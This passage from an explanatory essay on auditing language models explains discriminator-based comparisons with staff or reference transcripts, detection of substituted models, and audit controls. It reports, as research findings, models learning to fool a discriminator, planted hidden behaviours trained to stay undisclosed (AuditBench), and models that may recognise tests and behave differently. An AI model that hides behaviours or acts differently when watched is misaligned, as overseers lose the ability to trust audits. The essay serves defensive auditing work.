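The participants' judgments were also not fully independent of the score. Of the 55 who explained how they had decided, 22 mentioned brevity, the trait with by far the largest weight in the score. The Turing tests showed that people often rely on cues like this even when they are misleading.

The score lists traits separately, so the researchers could see which ones had changed. The conversations became much more alike in several traits, including brevity, follow-up questions and staying on topic. Real patients vary, and some ramble, so a discriminator trained on hundreds of conversations could learn to detect the uniformity.

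Some weights are also strange. "Uses natural, idiomatic phrasing" has a negative weight, so a conversation with less natural phrasing scores higher when all other ratings are equal. Such a weight can help classify conversations when the traits overlap, but it makes a poor instruction for a model.

### Does the judge's approval still count?

Once a model has trained on a judge's scores, that judge's approval is weak evidence that the model behaves like the reference. Suppose the shop trains its model on the discriminator's score, and the discriminator's accuracy falls from 80% to 52%. The model may have stopped offering vouchers instead of refunds, or it may have learned to fool the discriminator with something like "fantastic! how are you?", and the shop can't tell which from the accuracy alone.

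The problem affects only a finding of no difference. If a new discriminator can still tell the trained model's held-out chats from the staff's, the two differ, regardless of how the shop trained the model. The shop can therefore recover some of the lost evidence by using a judge that had no part in the training.

Several of these studies support using such judges. In the Adversarial Turing Test, more training on the latest attacks let the discriminator recover from attacks that had fooled it. Ma and colleagues had the answers rated by three language models that were not used in training. All three preferred the version trained with stored answers in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 1 to 2 points. The comparisons are not independent, since they share requests and scoring instructions, and two of the three judges belong to the same Qwen family as one of the students. Still, the results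 make it unlikely that the gains came only from exploiting one discriminator.

A judge can still be somewhat useful after being trained against the model it judges. Cai and colleagues had their policy write 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and let the critic choose among them in a knockout tournament. For the largest model, accuracy rose from 57.8% with a single answer to 68.4% with the critic's choice. The critic could still recognise better answers after long training against the policy that wrote them, although it had trained on a store of all past answers, which an ordinary discriminator lacks.

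A judge withheld from training is no longer independent once it influences a decision. Ye and colleagues saved a version of each model every 50 steps and reported the one with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose answers were not too long. GPT-4o never provided a reward, but picking the best of dozens of versions is a mild form of training on its score, so the human comparisons are more convincing. The researchers also needed a predefined metric, the length limit, to guard against a failure they already knew about.

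Kannan and Vinyals suggested in 2017 that each research group could contribute a discriminator, so that new systems would be tested against a variety of them. The shop could do this on a small scale by training several kinds of discriminator and using only some of them to improve the model. It would also set aside some staff chats that no discriminator has seen, and train a new discriminator from scratch on the finished model's chats. Discriminators that all learned from the same 2,000 staff chats might still miss the same flaws, so the shop should also test them on the copy of its model that offers too many vouchers.

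## What should the reference transcripts be?

Every discriminator in the shop's audit learns from staff chats, so the audit treats whatever the staff do as correct. A metric for vouchers would contain an explicit judgement that the model should not offer them to customers who are entitled to a refund. Without metrics, the shop makes that judgement when it picks the reference. If the reference were chats by an older model that offered vouchers just as often as the new one, the audit would show no difference in vouchers, even though the new model would still be offering them to customers who are entitled to a refund.

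The table compares four possible references, assuming a discriminator good enough to find any difference that matters.

| Reference | What a match would mean | What a difference could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | The model behaves as people usually do, including when they flatter, lie and make mistakes | A fault, or more knowledge or patience than most people have |
| Selected experts | The model shares the experts' habits, good and bad | A fault, a harmless habit or an improvement on the experts |
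| An approved earlier version of the model | Nothing noticeable has changed, so any old faults remain | An update changed something, for better or worse |
| The model a provider claims to serve | The customer gets the model it pays for, however good that is | Another model, another setting or an unfair comparison |

### Ordinary people

*Learning to Play* (2026) points out that some human behaviour is unintelligent and some intelligent behaviour is inhuman, such as doing complicated sums quickly and correctly. A discriminator's accuracy rises if the model lacks the first kind of behaviour or shows the second. If the shop's model explained the returns deadline as politely the sixth time as the first, its patience would help the discriminator identify it as a model.

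Mei, Xie and colleagues (2024) found differences of this kind in *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*, which compared chatbots with records from 108,314 people. About 88,600 of them, mostly students, had played economic games, and the rest had taken a personality test. On the personality test, ChatGPT-4 scored fairly close to the median person on all five traits.

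The games showed larger differences. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do best together if both cooperate, but each earns more by defecting. ChatGPT-4 cooperated in the first round 91.7% of the time, compared with 45.1% for people. In games about sharing money, many people kept everything, which neither version of ChatGPT ever did. A discriminator would therefore have identified ChatGPT-4 partly by its generosity.

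Mei and colleagues used a different test. They drew one choice by the chatbot and one by a random person, and counted whichever was more common among people as the more human. By this test, ChatGPT-4 did better than a random person in five of eight comparisons and on average. But the test favours a model that always makes the most common human choice, as they note.

In the prisoner's dilemma, most people (54.9%) defect, so a model that always defected could never lose this test. But its total variation distance from people would be 0.451, almost the same as the 0.466 for ChatGPT-4, which did badly on this game.

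Newer models still vary less than people. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on records from the same games platform and on personality surveys. The models mostly had to predict people's answers, so this was not a strict replication. For six leading general-purpose models, the standard deviation of the predictions was 53% to 70% of the human one. Claude Opus 5 came closest to the human averages but had the narrowest spread of the six. Centaur-70B, a model trained on psychology experiments, reached 93%.

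### Selected experts

To use only its ten best employees as the reference, the shop has to choose them by some criterion, such as few complaints or short chats, and that criterion is a predefined metric. If it picks the fastest employees, a model that takes time to explain things will look worse than it would against the whole staff. The discriminator will also learn anything else the ten have in common, such as a greeting they picked up from the same trainer.

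Even when a model clearly differs from skilled people, it can be hard to judge whether the difference is for better or worse. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compared people's feedback on essays with feedback from six language models. Corrections made up 25% of the human comments and 56% of the models' comments, and commands appeared in 47% of the human comments and 73% of the models'. A discriminator could easily use these differences to tell the two apart, but its accuracy wouldn't show whether students learn more when they are corrected more often.

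### Human text is scattered

Human transcripts come from many people with different habits, while a model's all come from one source. Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Human Texts Are Outliers*, used a neural network to turn texts into points and measured the distances between them. The human texts were 0.47 apart on average. The model-written texts were only 0.30 apart, even though they came from 27 different models.

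The scatter seems to be mainly in style. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 human essays with as many by language models on the same topics. The average distance in style was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for the models, but the average distances in content were nearly identical (0.825 and 0.824). *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) cautions that such distances capture only part of how similar two texts seem to readers.

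Some newer models may be more varied. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), reviews by Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus and two versions of GPT-5.2 were spread about as widely as human reviews, while those by Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek 3.2 formed tight clusters. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a two-dimensional plot, which can distort the size of clusters, and because the models were imitating particular authors.

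Scatter causes trouble for a discriminator trained on few people. It may learn what those people have in common and then misjudge everyone else. Zeng and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the classifier does almost perfectly on its training distribution. They measure mistakes by cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident errors most. If a classifier's loss on the training distribution is within Δ of the lowest possible, its excess loss on the full range of human texts can be more than

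0.9 × (share of human texts) × (D + 1) × Δ

where D measures how far the human texts used for training are from the full range. Suppose half of all the texts are human, and the training texts evenly cover one twentieth of the human range. Then D + 1 is 20, and the excess loss can be more than nine times as large on the full range as in training. The theorem shows that such a classifier exists, but not that training will produce it.

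An experiment by Zeng and colleagues suggests that the problem is real. They trained a network to place machine texts close to a central point and treated anything far from that point as human. On a varied set of texts, its AUROC was 98.3%, compared with 89.0% for an ordinary two-class classifier. On kinds of text absent from training, it still reached 97.9%, while an earlier detector fell from 95.6% to 76.5%. Part of the network's training still used human examples for contrast.

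The shop can check for this problem by reserving all the chats by ten of the 50 employees for testing. The result will show whether the discriminator can recognise staff chats by people who weren't in its training data. If the shop instead splits the 2,000 staff chats at random, all 50 employees will appear in both the training and test data, and the discriminator can succeed by recognising them individually.

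Because employees handle chats differently, a perfect match is also an odd goal. A model that handled every chat in the same sensible way would differ from the staff as a group, but so would any single employee. Mei and colleagues make the same point about comparing one chatbot with thousands of people. The shop could train a discriminator to tell each employee from the other 49 and use those accuracies as a baseline for how accurately a discriminator tells the model from the staff. Each employee has only about 40 chats, so the baseline would be rough, and the shop would need to limit the model to 40 chats as well.

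### An earlier version of the model

If the reference is another model, the auditor can have it answer the same requests as often as necessary, and the scatter of human text no longer matters. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a two-sample test for this situation. It needs no trained classifier. It compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same character (or token). Then

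distance = average count within the reference + average count within the audited answers − 2 × average count between the two

Suppose two reference answers agree at 20 positions on average, two audited answers at 24, and a reference answer and an audited answer at 18. The distance is 20 + 24 − 2 × 18 = 8. To test whether 8 is more than chance would produce, the auditor can shuffle the labels "reference" and "audited" many times and count how often the distance is at least 8.

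This test can detect very small changes. Gao, Liang and Guestrin trained a Llama model further on 1,000 examples. After the model had gone through the examples once, the test distinguished it from the original more than half the time. The test detected the change even when the extra training was on code and the test prompts were paragraphs from Wikipedia.

If the supplier updates the shop's model, a test this sensitive may find a significant difference, but the difference could be anything from a new greeting to a new refund policy. A match with the earlier version is reassuring only if somebody examined that version and approved it for good reasons. If it already offered too many vouchers, the test would also flag an update that fixed the problem.

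### The model a provider claims to serve

Many companies sell access to models they didn't make. A provider might save money by storing the model's numbers less precisely, or by substituting a cheaper model. The customer wants the original model, so the goal is a match with the reference. Researchers have tested this case far more thoroughly than the others.

In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, Model Equality Testing had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as reduced precision and hidden watermarks. Gao, Liang and Guestrin then applied it to 31 endpoints from summer 2024, each of which was one provider's version of a Llama model. Eleven differed from the versions Meta had released, and one of those was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

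Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, identifies models from one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell". Most models give the same popular answers, but each also has unusual ones that it repeats. Parikh built a profile of each of 94 models from its earlier answers. For each new answer, a model scores

log[(times the model gave this answer before + 0.1) ÷ (number of its earlier answers + 0.1 × V)]

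where V is the number of different answers that all the models gave, plus one. The method adds up the scores and picks the model with the highest total. Suppose V is 20, model A answered "petrichor" (the smell of rain on dry ground) six times out of eight, and model B never did. A new "petrichor" has probability 6.1 ÷ 10 = 0.61 under A and 0.1 ÷ 10 = 0.01 under B, so it counts 61 to 1 in favour of A. With forty such answers, Parikh picked the right model 92.5% of the time, whereas guessing would succeed 1.1% of the time.

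In October 2026, Parikh tested 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Answers from 92 endpoints matched the claimed model. One of the other four, sold as Llama 4 Maverick, was almost certainly a different model. Its answers resembled those of Google's Gemma 4, it usually named itself Gemma 4 when asked, and its billed input token counts matched Gemma 4's exactly. The provider maintained that it was serving Llama 4 Maverick.

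Another endpoint, sold as Kimi K2.5, answered like its predecessor, Kimi K2. When Parikh switched off reasoning at other providers of Kimi K2.5, their answers looked like Kimi K2's too, so a likely explanation is that this endpoint also had reasoning switched off. The remaining two cases are unresolved.

Finding the closest model is a looser test than checking for equality. Parikh also compared each endpoint with other providers of the same model, and 22 differed significantly. Eighteen of those were still closest to their stated model, so they probably differed in settings or added instructions. Such differences matter only to customers who need identical behaviour as well as the right model.

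### Honest models that fail the test

All these tests compare answers from new conversations. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) studies later turns, when a dishonest reseller might have passed the first four turns to the model the customer pays for and the rest to a cheaper one. In Tian's eight-turn conversations, this would save 52% to 61% of the bill.

The cheaper model picks up the style of the earlier replies, which makes the switch harder to detect. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took over from Claude Sonnet 5.5, a trained classifier detected it 72% of the time, down from 97% when DeepSeek had written the whole conversation. For Claude Haiku 5.5, detection fell from 87% to 54%.

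An audit can also wrongly flag an honest reseller, because a long conversation changes a model's answers even if nobody replaces the model. Asked for a random digit, Gemma 3 27B answered 3 in 94% of new conversations but 7 in 77% of long ones. Tian set a threshold using random-number questions in new conversations and applied it to long ones. That threshold wrongly flagged the genuine Sonnet in 28% of the long conversations and the genuine Gemma in all of them. Model Equality Testing, also using references from new conversations, rejected each of nine genuine models at least 55% of the time.

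### A rank test with 19 references

Tian's solution, called LINEUP, takes its references from the same point in the same conversation. The auditor sends the full conversation so far to the official model several times and collects its replies. A score then measures how typical each reply is of the claimed model, for example using a classifier's output. If L of the m references score lower than the reseller's reply and T score exactly the same, then

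u = [L + R × (T + 1)] ÷ (m + 1)

where R is a random number between 0 and 1. A small u means that the reply is less typical of the claimed model than the model's own replies.

With 19 references and no ties, the reseller's reply can rank in any of 20 places. If three references score lower, u lies between 3/20 and 4/20, which is not suspicious. If none scores lower, u lies between 0 and 1/20, so the auditor rejects the reply at the 5% level. An honest reseller's reply comes from the same model as the references, in the same circumstances, so it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. It therefore ranks last one time in 20, so the false-alarm rate is exactly 5% whatever score the auditor uses, though a poor score makes cheating harder to detect.

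Nineteen is the smallest number of references with which a single reply can always fail at this level. With four, a reply in last place has a u anywhere between 0 and 0.2, and only a quarter of that range is below 0.05. Tian used four references to save money and combined several turns with Fisher's method:

F = −2 × (ln u₁ + ln u₂ + … + ln uₖ)

In a four-turn conversation, the auditor rejects at the 5% level if F exceeds 15.5. Suppose the reseller's reply comes last every time, with u values of 0.10, 0.04, 0.15 and 0.08. Only one of these is below 0.05, but F is 19.9, so the conversation fails.

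In tests on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, LINEUP wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest conversations and caught 81% of those with a substitute after four turns. The 16 reference replies for a Sonnet conversation cost about $0.45. But the references have to be recent. In an earlier run, Tian collected them two to four days late, and three of 24 honest Sonnet conversations failed the test. That run also used a different reasoning setting, but Tian attributes the failures to the delay.

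The score determines which differences count. In Tian's experiments on smaller models, a score based on exact word probabilities rejected every conversation after a change of temperature, but the same change barely affected a classifier trained to recognise models. Choosing the score is therefore the auditor's second value judgement, after choosing the reference.

### What the two sets of transcripts must share

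The reference and audited transcripts should have the same prompts, including any hidden instructions, and the same conversation history, settings and length. Otherwise the discriminator may detect a difference in how the auditor collected them. According to Parikh, another study found that Model Equality Testing rejects honest models 67% of the time when a provider adds hidden instructions. Settings include temperature and reasoning. For human staff, the equivalent might be access to the customer's order history.

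The shop should compare chats with the same number of turns, because behaviour can change as an interaction continues. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, had open models play a ten-round game in which four players contribute to a shared pool. In the first round, eight of 11 models contributed about as much as people do, but by the end none did. If the shop compared only opening replies, it might find a match that wouldn't last. The replies need not be equally long, since long-windedness may be one of the differences the shop wants to find.

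Matching the history takes more care when people wrote the reference transcripts. If the shop cuts staff chats halfway and lets the model continue, the model will probably pick up some of the staff's style, as DeepSeek picked up Sonnet's. The discriminator would then underestimate how much the model differs from staff when it handles a whole chat. The shop should also take chats that the model has handled from the start and have employees write the next reply.

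With 19 employees answering the same message, the shop could use Tian's rank test to check whether its model's reply could pass for a twentieth employee's. The model's reply might rank last because it offered a voucher instead of a refund, or because it was the only one to quote the right deadline.

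## When does the verdict bear on the behaviours that matter?

Even with a sensible reference, a discriminator can reach high accuracy using differences no customer would care about, and serious differences can exist even when its accuracy is low. Pagan and colleagues' computational Turing test illustrates both problems.

### Nine models imitating social media users

Pagan and colleagues had nine open models reply to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit as particular users would. Each prompt asked for one sentence and described the user's interests and style. The trained classifier distinguished the models' replies from people's with at least 85% accuracy for every model on every platform.

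The researchers then tried to make the replies harder to detect. Showing the model ten of the user's own replies lowered detection accuracy by roughly 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. The description of the user made almost no difference. Training the models further on the users' replies made some models' replies harder to detect and others' easier. With the best combination, accuracy fell to between 75% and 85% for most of the base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Finally, each model wrote 20 replies per post, and a second classifier picked the one most likely to pass as human. This usually lowered accuracy by another 5 to 10 points, but never to 50%.

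Before calibration, hashtags and emojis were among the best clues that a post on X came from a model, but they mattered much less afterwards. Average word length then became the leading clue on all three platforms, and toxicity remained important. Some of the difference in word count may come from the experiment, since the human users were not limited to one sentence.

The models that were hardest to detect were not always closest to people in topic and emotion. Pagan and colleagues counted words in 194 categories, such as affection, politics and aggression. Llama-3.1-8B and Apertus were among the hardest models to detect, yet they differed significantly from people in more categories than most of the others. Calibration removed many of these differences, but on X three models still had some, including these two. The number of significant differences doesn't show how large they are. Presumably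 many were too small to identify a single reply but added up over thousands.

Replies that passed as human more easily were also less close in meaning to what the real user wrote. The table shows the median similarity between a model's reply and the real user's reply to the same post, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the closest possible match).

| Platform | Description of the user only | Best prompts, reply chosen to match the real one | Best prompts, reply chosen to pass as human |
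|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| X | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Reddit | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.19 |

The middle column has an unfair advantage because its selection used the real reply. Still, the 20 candidates often included one much closer in meaning to the real reply, and the classifier rarely chose it. The two methods picked the same reply only 5% to 10% of the time, when chance would give 5%. The losses in the last column are small, and most had already appeared with the better prompts, before any selection. But if the shop rewrote its model's instructions until the discriminator failed, the model might sound more like the staff while giving fewer of the answers they would give.

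### Taking the style out

Training rewards a discriminator only for correct labels, so it tends to learn whichever difference is easiest to use, and that difference is often trivial. *BehaviorBox* (2025) searched for features that distinguish Llama from OLMo, two families of language models. OLMo was better at predicting spaces, commas, semicolons and some HTML, while many of Llama's features involved quotation marks and tabs.

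One remedy is to have a language model rewrite every chat, whether from staff or the model, in the same plain style. The rewriting leaves its own traces, but they appear in both sets of chats. It could also change the content, for example by correcting a wrong deadline. The shop could check for this by rewriting chats with known faults and seeing whether the faults remain.

The evidence for this remedy is indirect, because Mitropolsky and colleagues told judges to ignore style but left it in the text. Most of the results they retested stayed stable, and the most notable exceptions came when Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge. Style therefore matters more for some pairs of models than for others, and the shop can't know in advance how much it matters for its own pair.

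Another remedy is to compare actions instead of wording. The shop's systems record each refund issued, voucher created and identity check completed. A discriminator that reads only these records can't rely on punctuation, and it can detect a model that promises refunds without issuing them. It would miss faults that appear only in what the model says, such as a wrong deadline.

*Exposure is not manifestation* (Shin, 2026) describes a small test of what such records add. Ten people judged whether a model had followed instructions in 29 sessions. Nine read only the text and a reference answer, and they barely agreed (a kappa of 0.13). By majority vote, they recognised none of the sessions in which the model had completed the task. The tenth also read the log of the model's actions and was the only one to come close to the true number. That person may have been a better judge, so the result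 is suggestive at most.

### Putting the difference into words

The auditor can also identify the differences and then decide which ones matter, instead of removing style. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, automated the first step. They trained a classifier to tell two sets of texts apart and used it to pick the most typical examples of each. GPT-3 was given five examples from each set and proposed descriptions, such as "is more positive". A second model then checked each description on 400 random pairs, because a pattern in ten texts may be a coincidence.

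The researchers tested the method on 54 datasets that people had already described. For 76% of them, at least one of its top five descriptions was close to the human one. The method also exposed shortcuts in datasets. Many researchers had used one dataset to test whether models can recognise subjective writing, apparently unaware that it contrasts film reviews with plot summaries. A classifier can do well on that dataset just by recognising plot summaries.

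An obvious difference can still hide the one the auditor cares about. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured this with 300 artificial problems. In one, the texts in the first set are all in English and most are about sport, while those in the second are all in French and most are about art. The system had to name the difference in topic. The table shows how often it named the right difference when GPT-4 proposed the descriptions.

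| | Told the goal | Not told the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions checked on more texts | 27% | 15% |
| Descriptions not checked | 8% | 5% |

Current models would probably do much better than GPT-4, but both precautions clearly helped. A goal is also far less specific than a metric. The shop doesn't need to have thought of vouchers to ask how the two sets of chats differ in resolving complaints.

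*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) adds a way to find differences beyond the obvious ones. GPT-4o compared two models' answers to the same prompts and proposed scales, such as from formal to friendly. Two other models judged which answer in each pair was higher on each scale, and the researchers dropped any scale on which these judges barely agreed. A simple classifier then used the remaining scales to predict which model wrote which answer. GPT-4o then proposed new scales based only on the pairs the classifier got wrong.

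On conversations in which Llama-3-70B competed with GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus, the classifier's accuracy was 68.7% after one round of discovery and 80.3% after three. With a list of ten common differences written in advance, it was 72.1%. The method beat the list only after further rounds on the leftover pairs. New scales helped little after three to five rounds.

This method can miss the kind of fault an auditor worries about. In an earlier study, 200 people compared human answers with ChatGPT's and listed the differences. *VibeCheck* found most of those differences, including ChatGPT's formality and length, but missed that ChatGPT may make up facts. Dunlap and colleagues attribute this to weaknesses in the model that proposes the scales. An invented fact looks much like a real one to a reader who doesn't check it, so the shop should give its describing model the returns policy along with the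 chats.

### An audit of altered models

The most developed version of this approach looks for side effects of altering a language model. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) give the original and altered models the same prompts, grouped by subject. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference. Another model receives that description and a single new answer, with no label showing its source, and gives a score from 0 to 100 for which of the two models the answer fits better. The method keeps a description if the scores separate the two models significantly, after a correction for the number of descriptions tested. Each description costs about $0.09 on average.

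To test whether the method finds known differences, the researchers gave a copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite one of 36 personas and ran the method four times for each. They counted only prompts written for other personas. In every run, at least one surviving description identified the planted persona, and on average 65% of the prompt groups produced such a description. But a persona affects many answers, so it is much easier to find than a habit confined to refund chats.

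The method also found changes that a list would almost certainly have missed. Pope and colleagues used an existing technique to change ten facts stored in a Llama model. A standard yes/no personality test showed almost no effect, but the method showed that the edited model kept bringing up Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. One of the edits had involved Tirana, the capital of Albania, but few auditors would have thought to count mentions of the country.

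Unlike the studies of simulated people, this one audits language models' own behaviour. But the reference is another model, the judge isn't trained on labelled transcripts, and no second system tries to fool it. Pope and colleagues also warn that the method is based on typical answers and may miss rare failures.

Even when a difference holds up on new data, a person has to decide whether it matters. *Beyond One Output* (2026) found that people who compare language models' outputs share no measure of similarity. One participant wondered whether stories with different plots count as similar if they are all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido.

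### What is the judge supposed to detect?

If the auditor already knows which behaviour to look for, a judge can check for it directly. Shin compared a small, specially trained auditor model of 146 million parameters with a leading general-purpose language model. Both judged 720 replies by AI companions. Half came from prompts meant to induce one of three faults: flattering agreement, encouraging emotional dependence, or inventing shared memories. The other half came from matched prompts that demanded honesty.

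The two things to detect were exposure, meaning that the reply came from a fault-inducing prompt, and manifestation, meaning that the fault appeared in the reply. Only 61% of the replies from such prompts showed the fault, so the two often differ. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Form of answer | Exposure, small auditor | Exposure, general judge | Manifestation, small auditor | Manifestation, general judge |
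|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor gives a score, judge says yes or no | 0.804 | 0.718 | 0.690 | 0.811 |
| Both give a score | 0.804 | 0.834 | 0.690 | 0.958 |
| Both say yes or no | 0.736 | 0.718 | 0.660 | 0.811 |

In the first row, the small auditor does better than the general judge on exposure and worse on manifestation. When both judges answer in the same form, they do not differ significantly on exposure, and the general judge is clearly better on manifestation. Its lead on manifestation is probably overstated, because the labels for which replies showed the fault came from another, similar language model, and some of the general judge's apparent accuracy may come from making the same mistakes.

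The shop's discriminator learns to tell which source a chat came from, not whether anything went wrong in it. If the model's chats are recognisable by their punctuation, the discriminator will flag the faultless ones too. To find the bad chats, the shop needs to give a judge a description of the fault.

The two judges missed different replies, so the shop could also combine them. The general judge alone caught 72% of the replies that showed a fault and wrongly flagged 0.4% of the rest. Flagging a reply when either judge flagged it caught 88%, but wrongly flagged 25% of the rest. Flagging a reply only when both judges agreed caught 51%, with no false alarms. The either-judge rule suits a shop that has people to read the flagged chats.

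### Models with planted behaviours

Auditors can test their methods on models with deliberately planted faults. *AuditBench* provides 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The models were also trained not to disclose these behaviours. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its planted behaviour.

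The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the target model, and 30.9% when it also had summaries of Petri conversations. It did best, at 58.0%, with a tool that had another model write many text openings for the target to continue. Success also depended on how the creators had planted the behaviour and trained the target to hide it, ranging from 51.3% for the easiest type of target to 22.2% for the hardest.

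None of the 13 sets of tools included a discriminator trained on reference transcripts, although the unaltered Llama would have been an ideal reference. These results therefore can't show whether such a discriminator would help. The most similar method is model diffing, which *Diff Mining* (2026) describes as comparing a model with the version it came from to infer what changed. Much model-diffing work examines the models' internal signals, which the shop's supplier may not share.

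A planted behaviour is useful as a control only if it appears. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance. Each model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts meant to trigger it, and at least 20 percentage points more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed. If a discriminator failed to detect the behaviour in one of the other six, the reason might be that there was little to detect.

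### Behaviour that never reaches the transcripts

One of the AuditBench behaviours is to give only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic, and to behave normally with everyone else. If no request in an audit mentions Anthropic, the model's transcripts look just like those of a model without the behaviour, and the best possible discriminator scores 50%. The questioning agent rarely discovered this behaviour by chatting. With a tool that makes the model write the user's messages, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The invented users kept saying that they worked at Anthropic, which revealed what to test.

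The verdict on an ordinary model can also depend on the choice of prompts. Pope and colleagues examined a Llama model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. With prompts about personality and values, testing confirmed none of the 135 proposed differences. With prompts that began a text about a person or thing, testing confirmed about 10 of 50, because the altered model gave vaguer and less accurate completions.

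*Diff Mining* mentions a technique that makes rare behaviours more frequent by exaggerating the differences between two models' next-word probabilities. The shop could use it to compare two versions of its model if the supplier provided those probabilities, but not to compare the model with human staff, because there are no such probabilities for people.

A model that recognises a test creates a similar problem. If it copies the staff during the audit but behaves differently with customers, the audit's transcripts will not show the difference. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures whether models can tell tests from real use by giving them a transcript and asking which it came from. It includes 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. The benchmark collects new evaluation transcripts from each model it tests, whereas an earlier dataset by Needham and colleagues used fixed transcripts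 from other models.

Shortcuts are possible here too. About 24% of the evaluation transcripts show an agent carrying out a task, compared with 44% of those from real use. If agent and chat results are pooled, a model that labels every agent transcript "real use" and every chat "test" would have a balanced accuracy of about 60%. And a model that can recognise tests doesn't necessarily behave differently in them.

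One advantage for the shop is that its requests come from real customers. It should collect fresh replies from the model it plans to use, as *EvalDetectBench* does with its transcripts. But realistic requests only make a test harder for the model to recognise. If the model still recognises the test and withholds a behaviour, no classifier can recover that behaviour from the replies.

### A worked audit of the shop's model

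The shop first makes controls: one copy of its model that never offers vouchers in refund chats, and others that offer them in 50%, 20% and 10% of those chats. It counts the vouchers to confirm that the copies follow their instructions. Then it trains a discriminator to tell each voucher copy from the copy that offers none.

Suppose 40% of the chats concern refunds, so 320 of the 800 held-out chats do. If vouchers are the only difference, the best possible accuracies are as follows.

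| Vouchers in refund chats | All 800 chats | The 320 refund chats |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 75% |
| 20% | 54% | 60% |
| 10% | 52% | 55% |
| Needed for significance at the 5% level | 52.9% | 54.6% |

Even a perfect discriminator would usually fail to detect the 10% copy by its accuracy on all chats, but it would have a reasonable chance if tested on refund chats alone. Counting only the discriminator's most confident labels would work better still, as with the rare harmful act, because about 16 of the 10% copy's 160 refund chats contain a voucher and none of the other copy's do.

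A discriminator can pass this control for the wrong reason. An instruction to offer vouchers might also make the copy apologise more, and the discriminator might be detecting the apologies. To check, the shop removes every request that led to a voucher from both sides and trains the discriminator again. If it still does better than chance, the instruction changed something besides the vouchers.

The real comparison will also contain differences in style, so the shop should plant one of those too, for example by having the 50% copy end every chat with "Have a lovely day!" The discriminator will then be almost perfect without using the vouchers. The shop can then check whether the later steps, which put the difference into words and examine the leftover pairs, still reveal the vouchers. If they don't, they could easily miss the vouchers in the real comparison too.

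The shop waits until then to compare its actual model with the staff, using the same requests and matched histories. Suppose the discriminator reaches 80%. A language model reads the returns policy and the training chats that the discriminator labels most confidently. It proposes that the shop's model makes fewer typing errors, writes longer apologies and offers more vouchers to customers who are entitled to refunds. The shop tests all three proposals on the held-out chats. Its model offered vouchers in 48 of 160 refund chats (30%) and the staff in 8 of 160 (5%), a gap of 25 percentage points, give or take 8. The shop also trains a discriminator on the records of actions alone and repeats the controls with those records.

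After launch, the shop can check whether the audit represented real use. It takes customers' opening messages from live chats, sends the same messages to the model in the test system, and trains a discriminator to tell the live first replies from the test ones. Because the messages are identical, any difference in the replies must come from the setting. If the discriminator can't tell the replies apart, the model may still behave differently later in live chats, or in first replies too rarely to detect.

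| Result | What the shop can conclude | What it should do next |
|---|---|---|
| The discriminator misses even the 50% copy | Nothing about the real model | Collect more chats or train a better discriminator |
| Staff and model are easy to tell apart, but only differences in style hold up on new chats | The model doesn't write like the staff, and may or may not act like them | Compare records of actions, and look again at the pairs that style doesn't explain |
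| The gap in vouchers holds up on new chats | The model offers more vouchers than the staff do for requests like these | Have a person decide whether that is wrong, and read the chats |
| The discriminator scores 51% on records of actions, after detecting the 20% copy there | A difference in recorded actions that is as common and as easy to learn as the planted one is unlikely | Search separately for rare acts, faults in wording and situations missing from the requests |
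| Live replies differ from test replies | The audit's chats don't fully represent real use | Compare settings and hidden instructions first, then consider whether the model recognises the test |
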